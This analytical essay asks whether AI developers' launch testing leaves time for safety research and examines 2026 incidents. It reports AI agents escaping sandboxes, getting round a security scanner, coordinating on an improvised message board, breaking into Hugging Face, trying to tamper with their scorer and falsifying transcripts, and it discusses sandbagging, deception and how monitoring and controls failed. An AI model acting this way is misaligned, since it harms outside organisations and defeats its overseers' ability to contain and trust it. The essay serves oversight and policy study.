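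A count of zero out of eight is limited evidence. If one in four of all the teams' papers described a wholly new danger, a random sample of eight would still include none about one time in ten. These eight also weren't chosen at random. Most are well-known papers about measuring capabilities, and a danger is easier to measure once somebody has defined it. The count is good evidence that this work doesn't routinely produce new threat models, but it doesn't show whether a team looks for them and rarely finds any, or doesn't look at all.

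Unpublished work makes the count even harder to interpret. Anthropic now plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with more analysis than its system cards contain. METR reviewed part of the first report and found that it relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. Some of that work may be as original as anything in the papers. Secrecy also hides new dangers more than known ones. OpenAI withheld its biology tasks even though they concerned known threats, and a team that found an unknown route to mass harm would have a much stronger reason to withhold it.

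## Does the pace of launches leave time for research?

A team could publish a new method every year and still do hardly any work outside the launch schedule. Estimating how much time launches leave for research requires knowing the team's size, how often it assesses a model, and how much work each assessment takes.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 30 assessment staff who each work 44 weeks a year, which gives 1,320 person-weeks. These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented. If the staff do assessments first and research with whatever time remains, then:

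research share = 1 − (launches per year × person-weeks per launch) ÷ (staff × weeks each person works)

| Launches per year | Person-weeks per launch | Person-weeks left | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 720 | 55% |
| 8 | 150 | 120 | 9% |
| 8 | 105, after automation | 480 | 36% |
| 12 | 105, after automation | 60 | 5% |

Doubling the launches from four to eight removes five-sixths of the research time. Automation that cuts the time per assessment by 30% then quadruples what remains, but four more launches use up nearly all of it. In general, an increase of about 43% in launches cancels out a 30% cut in time per assessment.

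The formula leaves out several things that would increase the share of time for research. It treats every assessment as a separate job, although staff reuse tests. If 60 of the 150 person-weeks per assessment went into tests that could serve all of a year's models, eight launches would take 780 person-weeks instead of 1,200 and leave 41% for research. The company could also hire ten more people, which would raise the share from 9% to 32% once they had learned the work. Some assessment work is also research. If a fifth of it taught the team something new about a danger, a team with eight launches would spend 27% of its year on research.

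The formula also assumes that a week is equally useful whenever it comes. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and a team whose spare time comes in scattered days between launches couldn't supervise a study like that.

No developer appears to publish the size of its assessment team or the hours the team spends on a launch, so outsiders can't calculate how much time is left for research. They have to infer it from release dates, testers' complaints and the companies' descriptions of their own methods.

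### How often models come out

The table lists some of the main models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released with system cards since August 2025. Each gap is the time since the same developer's previous entry.

| Developer | Model | Release | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 78 |
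| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 210 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | 7 April 2026 | 61 |
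| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 85 to 115 |

The list omits smaller models, updates and some larger releases, so the real gaps are often shorter. OpenAI's figure of 210 days is the most misleading, because OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-5.6 by June 2026. Anthropic's first five entries are 61 days apart on average, or about six launches a year. At that pace, the hypothetical team would have 32% of its time left before automation, though Anthropic's real team may be very different.

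Staff may have had more than 61 days to test a model that launched 61 days after the previous one, because they can start on an early version while the previous model is still being released. Different people can also assess different dangers at the same time.

A fast pace also makes old results go out of date sooner. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of them in November. A team that had judged the August model safe could hardly rely on that judgment three months later. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. Planning this way can save a team from having to argue that a model is below a threshold, but the team has to work on safeguards sooner.

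Counting launches also understates the work. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Learning that required testing, but the model appears in no list of launches. One model can also require several decisions. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. Companies now also make products for particular customers. In April 2026 OpenAI was finalising one with advanced hacking abilities for a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If such a product changes who can use a model or what it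 can do, staff may have to reconsider a finished assessment.

### Days instead of months

The best-known complaint about testing time predates the releases in the table. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that GPT-4's testers had been allowed six months. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

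Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person involved with o3, which OpenAI was about to release: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." It also cites a person familiar with GPT-4's testing, who said that staff discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If that's right, a test lasting a few days would have missed them, unless the testers already knew what to look for.

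OpenAI knew more about testing by 2025 than when it tested GPT-4. It had no framework or stock of automated tests then, and presumably spent some of the six months working out what to measure. The number of days is also a poor measure of the amount of work, since forty people can do a lot in a week. Comparing six months with a few days therefore overstates how much testing OpenAI gave up, though this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

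The sources also complained about gaps in the testing. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, for instance in biology, which takes custom data and outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o, an older model. Four months later, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss extensively for this purpose. OpenAI evidently found the time when a release depended on the result, but gpt-oss was a special case because its weights were public.

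Another complaint concerned checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its training is complete. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test these instead of the model that customers get. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI says it gives outside testers early checkpoints, some of its own results, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Testing early checkpoints is partly a way to gain time, but testers then have to trust that later training won't change the model much.

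Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had let it shorten the tests and pointed out that nobody has set a standard for how much special training a test should involve.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2024. According to an earlier report that Windows Central recounts, the company sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. All these accounts are anonymous, and people who think a launch went badly have more reason to call a journalist. But Robinson criticized OpenAI's rush between launches under his own name, after 12 safety reports, which makes the anonymous accounts easier to believe.

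Even if the sources are right, shorter tests don't quite show that assessments crowd out research. In the formula, spending less time on each assessment leaves staff more time for research. The reports support the critics only if OpenAI cut its tests because it had too many models to assess, and then used the hours it saved to assess the next one. They better support those who want stricter compliance, because a rule could require the slow tests that staff say they had to skip.

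### Automating the routine work

Four days after the Financial Times report, too soon to have been a reply, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which addresses the same problem. Developers used to need a long new training run to make a much better model. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning, which let a model work through a problem at length before answering, can unlock new capabilities with less training. Better models therefore arrive more often.

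Version 2 therefore relies on automated evaluations for routine testing. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists six products for which the company had already published results, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Four came out in the first two months of 2025, so OpenAI had good reason to look for a faster way to test.

Automation saves the most time on dangers that a team already knows how to measure. It helps less with the five dangers that OpenAI lists separately for further research in version 2: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these, improve how it measures them, and share summaries "where feasible".

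These promises have no dates. OpenAI must measure the dangers it tracks at every launch the framework covers, but it will review the research list only "periodically". March and Simon would expect the routine work to take priority over the research in this situation. Still, a researcher who wants time to study how a model might undermine its safeguards can point to a public document in which the company says it is investing in that work.

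The framework can also save time on smaller or altered versions of OpenAI's existing models, though this will probably help less as models improve. If the original model fell short of the High thresholds, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. By November 2026, OpenAI's best model had reached High or above in all three tracked categories, so versions derived from it don't qualify for this exemption.

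Models can also do some of the testing work. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug its own evaluation software and analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way. This is the most direct admission of time pressure in either company's cards, though Anthropic doesn't say what the staff would have done with more time. The 30% saving in the invented example might also be smaller in practice if staff have to spend some of the saved hours checking that the model hasn't tampered with its own test.

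In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to make capability evaluations precise, robust and able to scale across rapid product cycles, and also to lead a small team doing core research on preparedness. Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. An advertisement shows only what a company hopes someone will do, but this one suggests that OpenAI wanted the research to continue and expected the same person to keep up with the launches.

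### Why an assessment may take more work than it used to

The invented example assumes that every assessment takes the same amount of work until automation reduces it. Real assessments may be taking more work, because more capable models cross more thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biology evaluations for the High and Critical levels. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, and it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with that rating. For a weaker model, staff might have finished once they had shown that it didn't reach the thresholds.

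The results are also becoming harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz has a general worry that models may do badly on purpose. To rule this out, a team has to test the same ability another way, which takes longer than rerunning the original test. Nobody has a settled way to test a model that knows it is being tested, so the problem could lead a team to do good research, but at a launch it also adds to the work that staff have to finish before the deadline.

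System cards contain much that the frameworks don't require. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on preparedness begins on page 71, after chapters on subjects such as health advice, false statements and alignment. One of these earlier chapters, nearly 30 pages long, covers how well people can monitor the model, including whether it can control its written reasoning or evade a monitor. The chapter is close to a research paper, but it may be the work of OpenAI's alignment researchers, in which case it is little evidence of how much time the assessment team had.

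The GPT-6.2 card also has "additional informational assessments" in each of the three tracked categories, listed apart from the evaluations that informed the determinations. Their inclusion could mean that the team had time to spare, but they could equally be old tests that nobody has got round to retiring, like those Anthropic once kept reporting for completeness. Mowshowitz says the card contains many things that have to be there in case something goes wrong, and that look exactly as one would expect. He tried to skip them, but staff still had to write them.

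### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 seem to have given assessment staff only a limited chance to catch up on research, because the pauses also interrupted testing.

The first followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Many dangerous-capability evaluations need these abilities, since evaluators can't measure how well a model hacks unless it can run code. Staff fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

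On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, which increased the need for testing but reduced the company's ability to do it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its tests and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused, but OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

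By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Some assessment staff could presumably have worked on threat models in the meantime, which doesn't require access to a paused system. Others may have spent those weeks rebuilding the test environments. OpenAI hasn't said how the staff divided their time.

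OpenAI estimates that its improved monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. The monitoring also creates work for staff. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. It is unclear whether assessment staff have to answer these alerts. If they do, they now have work that continues between launches.

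A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The pause would have ended around the start of October, but Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems. The two accounts may be about different work, or training may have restarted in stages.

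On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to eventually become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Assessment staff could then have deadlines during training as well as at launch. If the invented team, with eight launches a year and automated tests, also had to document six training runs at 40 person-weeks each, its research share would fall from 36% to 18%. If the extra caution reduced launches to six, the share would recover to 34%.

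OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that the new rules slow its model releases. The day before, it had released GPT-6.2, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. That gap was shorter than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier, though GPT-6.2 might have come out even sooner under the old rules. The release also came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and Bloomberg describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's pace. Competition like this may make it hard for a company that slows down alone to give the extra weeks to its researchers.

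On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to training. He expects new capabilities to emerge as models get better at predicting text, and wrote that "we may not be testing for them today". Under his proposal, companies would stop at an agreed point until they reached a concrete research milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing. Development would then have to wait for the research, so researchers would no longer have to fit their work between launches.

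Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quickly pointed out a flaw in Pachocki's suggested measure. Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each token, and he expects the next transformative capabilities when its logarithm is around 0.68 to 0.7. But Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which spreads the same total error over more tokens. If two models each had a total error of 100 on a passage, one that divided it into 130 tokens would score 0.77 and one that divided it into 145 would score 0.69. Only the second would be in Pachocki's range, although both predicted the passage equally well. The problem looks fixable, for instance by measuring the error per character, and Pachocki said the limits should also use other measurements.

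## Did the teams miss the dangers that appeared in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. If framework duties had crowded out research, failures like these should have happened before anyone had a way to measure them. The incidents are useful for testing this because fifteen months earlier OpenAI had published a list of dangers it planned to study.

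### The long-running model

OpenAI came closest to conceding the critics' point in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It had trained an internal model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited use inside the company, staff saw "novel failures" that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed.

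One incident happened while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's chat service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted its entry. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it.

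In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner stopped it, it got around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI cut off access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. This included a command that would have sent a stop signal to every process the model could control on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

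### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published this account, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents were attempting ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks on which Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software, and so reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems.

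Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, though some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

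Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, which neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's creators had intended. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with it. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first evening.

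OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as looking for solutions online. The difference matters for designing the next test. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but under the other explanation, agents that already had the answers would still have had a reason to attack.

METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR says its investigators kept in mind while editing the report that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions.

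According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside testing partners had also found incidents in which recent models had acted beyond the boundaries of a test.

### What OpenAI had expected

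Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no launch thresholds for the five dangers it lists as "research categories," but it describes what the company might do about each one.

| Research category | The danger | OpenAI's possible response | Resemblance to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | A model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked danger | Close |
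| Sandbagging | A model behaves differently in safety tests from how it would in real use | Find a way to draw out its full ability, or assume a cautious upper bound | Slight; agents tampered with tests, but to score higher |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | A model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources | Make it a tracked danger | Partial; agents acquired login details and used outside computers |
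| Undermining Safeguards | A model deceives people, sabotages safeguards or colludes with the models overseeing it | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour | Close |
| Nuclear and Radiological | A model helps someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government | None |

The best prediction is in the framework's entry on cybersecurity, outside this list. OpenAI warned there that models with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This fairly describes what happened to OpenAI's own infrastructure in July 2026, but it doesn't cover the attack on another company or the cooperation between hundreds of agents.

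OpenAI had also given autonomy a lower priority. The first version of its framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single danger. In version 2, OpenAI kept tracking self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research list, saying the threat models for them were not mature enough. So OpenAI once had to measure, at launches, the danger that most resembles the incidents.

OpenAI continued to publish related research. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o had already reported that the model never completed a full test of replicating itself and acquiring resources. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that reasoning models cheat on coding tasks, and that a second model can catch much of this by reading their written reasoning. They also found that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research,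 which tests models for deception, published tests of covert behaviour that included sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 tests of whole cyberattacks were relevant to long-range autonomy. According to the framework, classified information complicates work on nuclear threats, so published papers would be a poor guide to what OpenAI knew about those.

METR had found similar behaviour two months before the attack. According to an online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents that METR analysed involved deception.

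### Four explanations

People had already studied cheating, escape from sandboxes and long autonomous attacks, and OpenAI notes that its work on models gaming their rewards goes back a decade. Cooperation between agents looks much newer. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. One of METR's investigators, who presumably knew about the cheating METR had already documented, titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me".

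OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. It later found that in rare cases the models had learned to improvise other ways to communicate when the tool was off, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one training run. A researcher with time to read the training records might have found this in the spring. This episode is the critics' best evidence from 2026, although nobody has said that a researcher proposed such a study and had no time for it.

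Another possibility is that OpenAI had studied the danger but left it out of its launch tests. This fits the long-running model well, because OpenAI admits that tests built for shorter tasks may miss what happens in long ones. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI had measured the problem and released the model with safeguards. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

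The same card reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In August, OpenAI wrote that the July agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". Both statements could be correct, because another model did most of the work and the agents pooled their discoveries. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. A team that tested a single agent could therefore have got an accurate result and still underestimated the danger.

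A better launch test might not have prevented the attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to launch. It attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before a large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it's unclear whether running tens of thousands of agents through a benchmark counts as a deployment.

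Poor security explains much more of the July attack. By 26 May, agents in training had used the software service to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen agents using a message board and getting internet access they were not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents attempting ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the next day agents had a new way to pass messages.

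Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, in early July. But some staff had seen it more than six weeks before the attack. A rule that any escape stops the run until a senior person has reviewed it might have fixed this, whereas giving researchers more free time would not have. Such a rule is much closer to what advocates of stricter compliance want.

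Weak security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found that models had sometimes been rewarded after breaking into off-limits parts of their environment, and that this behaviour had become more common over one run. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. A stronger sandbox would have contained these models, but they would still have been inclined to look for a way out.

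OpenAI explains the failures of its long-running model by saying that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Taken literally, this is surely true, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which uses it to argue for iterative deployment, the practice that Robinson criticised when he resigned. It is a weak excuse for the July attack, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents escape by then.

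OpenAI argues that developers must pair tests with close monitoring because tests are incomplete. During the ExploitGym runs, it did not use the monitoring it applies in its own products. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that an automatic reviewer available to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it checked. Staff could have kept such a reviewer running even with other safeguards off.

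The two episodes probably have different main causes. OpenAI lacked suitable tests for the long-running model. In the Hugging Face episode, people at OpenAI had enough information to stop the runs but didn't.

Internal records could settle some of this. Research proposals written between April 2025 and May 2026 would show whether staff wanted to test long-running agents but were too busy with launches, or whether nobody suggested it. Messages sent after 26 May and 27 June would show how widely the warnings were shared. California's lawsuit might make some of these documents public.

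Experiments could help answer the remaining questions. OpenAI could run its old launch tests on the research model that led the attack. If the tests flagged the model, OpenAI had an adequate test and hadn't used it in time. If they didn't, researchers who had not read about the incidents could write new tests using only the 2025 framework. If those tests caught the behaviour, OpenAI could hardly claim that it was impossible to anticipate. Running the same model in a properly isolated environment would also show how often it still tries to escape, which would help separate the alignment problem from the security problem.

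METR wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the misbehaviour had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its August report excluded the earlier incidents in training, so METR could not answer these questions there.

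### Tests built from the incidents

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and created new tests based on what had happened. One measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it means that a model's good behaviour may depend heavily on its instructions, which staff change whenever they test its full ability.

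By September the results were much better. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions, so some of its misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

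GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's November model for security specialists, was tested on a version of ExploitGym with a honeypot, a decoy service that the model has no permission to attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model left the decoy alone in 99.93% of tests without its usual safety instructions and in 100% with them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives 94.49% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, without the instructions. The failure rate without the instructions fell from about one in 18 to about one in 1,400.

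How OpenAI got the improvement partly determines whether it is a sign of recovering research or just a longer checklist. If OpenAI trained its models on situations much like the test, they may have learned to avoid decoys without learning to respect limits in general. OpenAI evidently saw that readers might worry about this, and six days after publishing Astra's system card, it revised the card to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to both the training and the Hugging Face incident. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

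Outside testers had already found such a setting. Socket, a software security company, notes that the same system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. A model can apparently score perfectly on a test built from one incident and still overstep its limits in a different way.

Other findings are better signs that OpenAI was doing research. Its staff found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. These findings suggest causes that any developer can look for, such as impossible tasks and very long runs. OpenAI also says that when its long-running model improved on tests derived from real failures,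 the model behaved more safely in actual use. If outsiders could confirm that, it would be good evidence that the tests measure something real.

OpenAI has also used its models to look for new ways to escape isolated environments. According to Help Net Security, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined software flaws to break out of such environments in controlled tests, and OpenAI used what it learned to patch software and tighten its network. An open-ended search like this can find a weakness that nobody has listed. Concern about whether models stay within set limits was also part of the reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

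It's less clear who deserves the credit. OpenAI reports the honeypot test in the alignment section of Astra's system card, separately from its preparedness work, and the company had reportedly broken up its Preparedness team by then. The new tests may show that the alignment researchers had time for research but reveal little about the people who assess launches.

The honeypot may not stay useful for long. It can still catch a future model that behaves worse, but with scores this close to 100%, it can hardly distinguish between two that behave well. Even a failure rate of 0.07% would mean that about 14 agents in a run of 20,000 attacked something they had no permission to touch. In July the agents shared what they found, so a better test would also measure how many others join in once one of them has got out.

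## Does reorganising the teams protect research?

March and Simon thought managers could protect open-ended work by giving it its own unit. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in 2026, though mainly for other reasons, and Anthropic rewrote the rules its staff work under. Neither change was a clean test of this idea. OpenAI's came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which would have disrupted the safety staff's plans under any structure.

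A developer has four main options. It can keep one central assessment team, spread specialists across existing teams by subject, merge its safety staff into the research division, or give some of the checking to outsiders. Nobody has measured the effects of these options, so the table shows what one would expect from each, judging by who does the work and whom they answer to.

| Arrangement | Routine work | Choice of research questions | Power over launches | View of all the dangers |
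|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central team | Falls on the team | Wide, but launches come first | Advice, often through one senior person | Good for the models it tests |
| Specialists by subject | Each group has fewer tests to run | Wide within a subject, narrow between subjects | Depends on the leads' manager | Poor unless someone combines the results |
| Safety merged into research | Staff can share it with the people who train the models | Better access, but a research executive sets priorities | Potentially strong | Good, if staff pass on what they see |
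| Some outside checking | May add requests | Free within an agreed scope | None directly | Limited to what the company shows |

OpenAI now combines the last three, so its record can't show what any one of them does alone.

### Doing the work and checking it

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) adapts a risk-management model from banking and other industries for AI companies. In the first line, the people who build a product and their managers are responsible for its risks. In the second, risk and compliance specialists advise the builders and challenge their decisions. In the third, internal audit checks the first two lines and reports to the board instead of to management. Several groups with different bosses then have a chance to catch a mistake.

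Assessment teams don't fit neatly into one line of defence. According to Constantin, OpenAI's Preparedness team both judged whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. People who spent months building a safeguard are poorly placed to judge whether it is good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group offers a second opinion, but it advises management, so it isn't an audit function in Schuett's sense.

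A separate checker can help find flaws in an assessment, as METR did with Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6. The survey had no answer option for very low probabilities. The omission looks obvious now, but METR, which had not designed the survey, was the first to point it out publicly.

Schuett's model is meant to reduce risk, but it also suggests a way to free up researchers' time. Researchers could invent the tests, while a second group ran them at each launch and wrote the verdict. The second group would have the deadlines, so the researchers could study something for six months without a release interrupting them.

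This has a drawback. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks went well partly because the same researchers had to find where their defence failed and then repair it. A group that only runs other people's tests may also be slow to notice when one has stopped working. Banks have had a similar problem. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) listed a lack of skills and expertise and a lack of independence among the weaknesses of banks' second lines. The skills problem is probably worse at an AI developer, because drawing out everything a model can do takes much the same expertise as training it.

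In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett also proposed that auditors could take reports from whistleblowers and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. Both might have helped OpenAI in the weeks before the July attack, when leaders missed warnings that other staff had seen. But somebody has to write the records that auditors need, so Power's warning about people choosing tasks for how well they can document them would apply here too.

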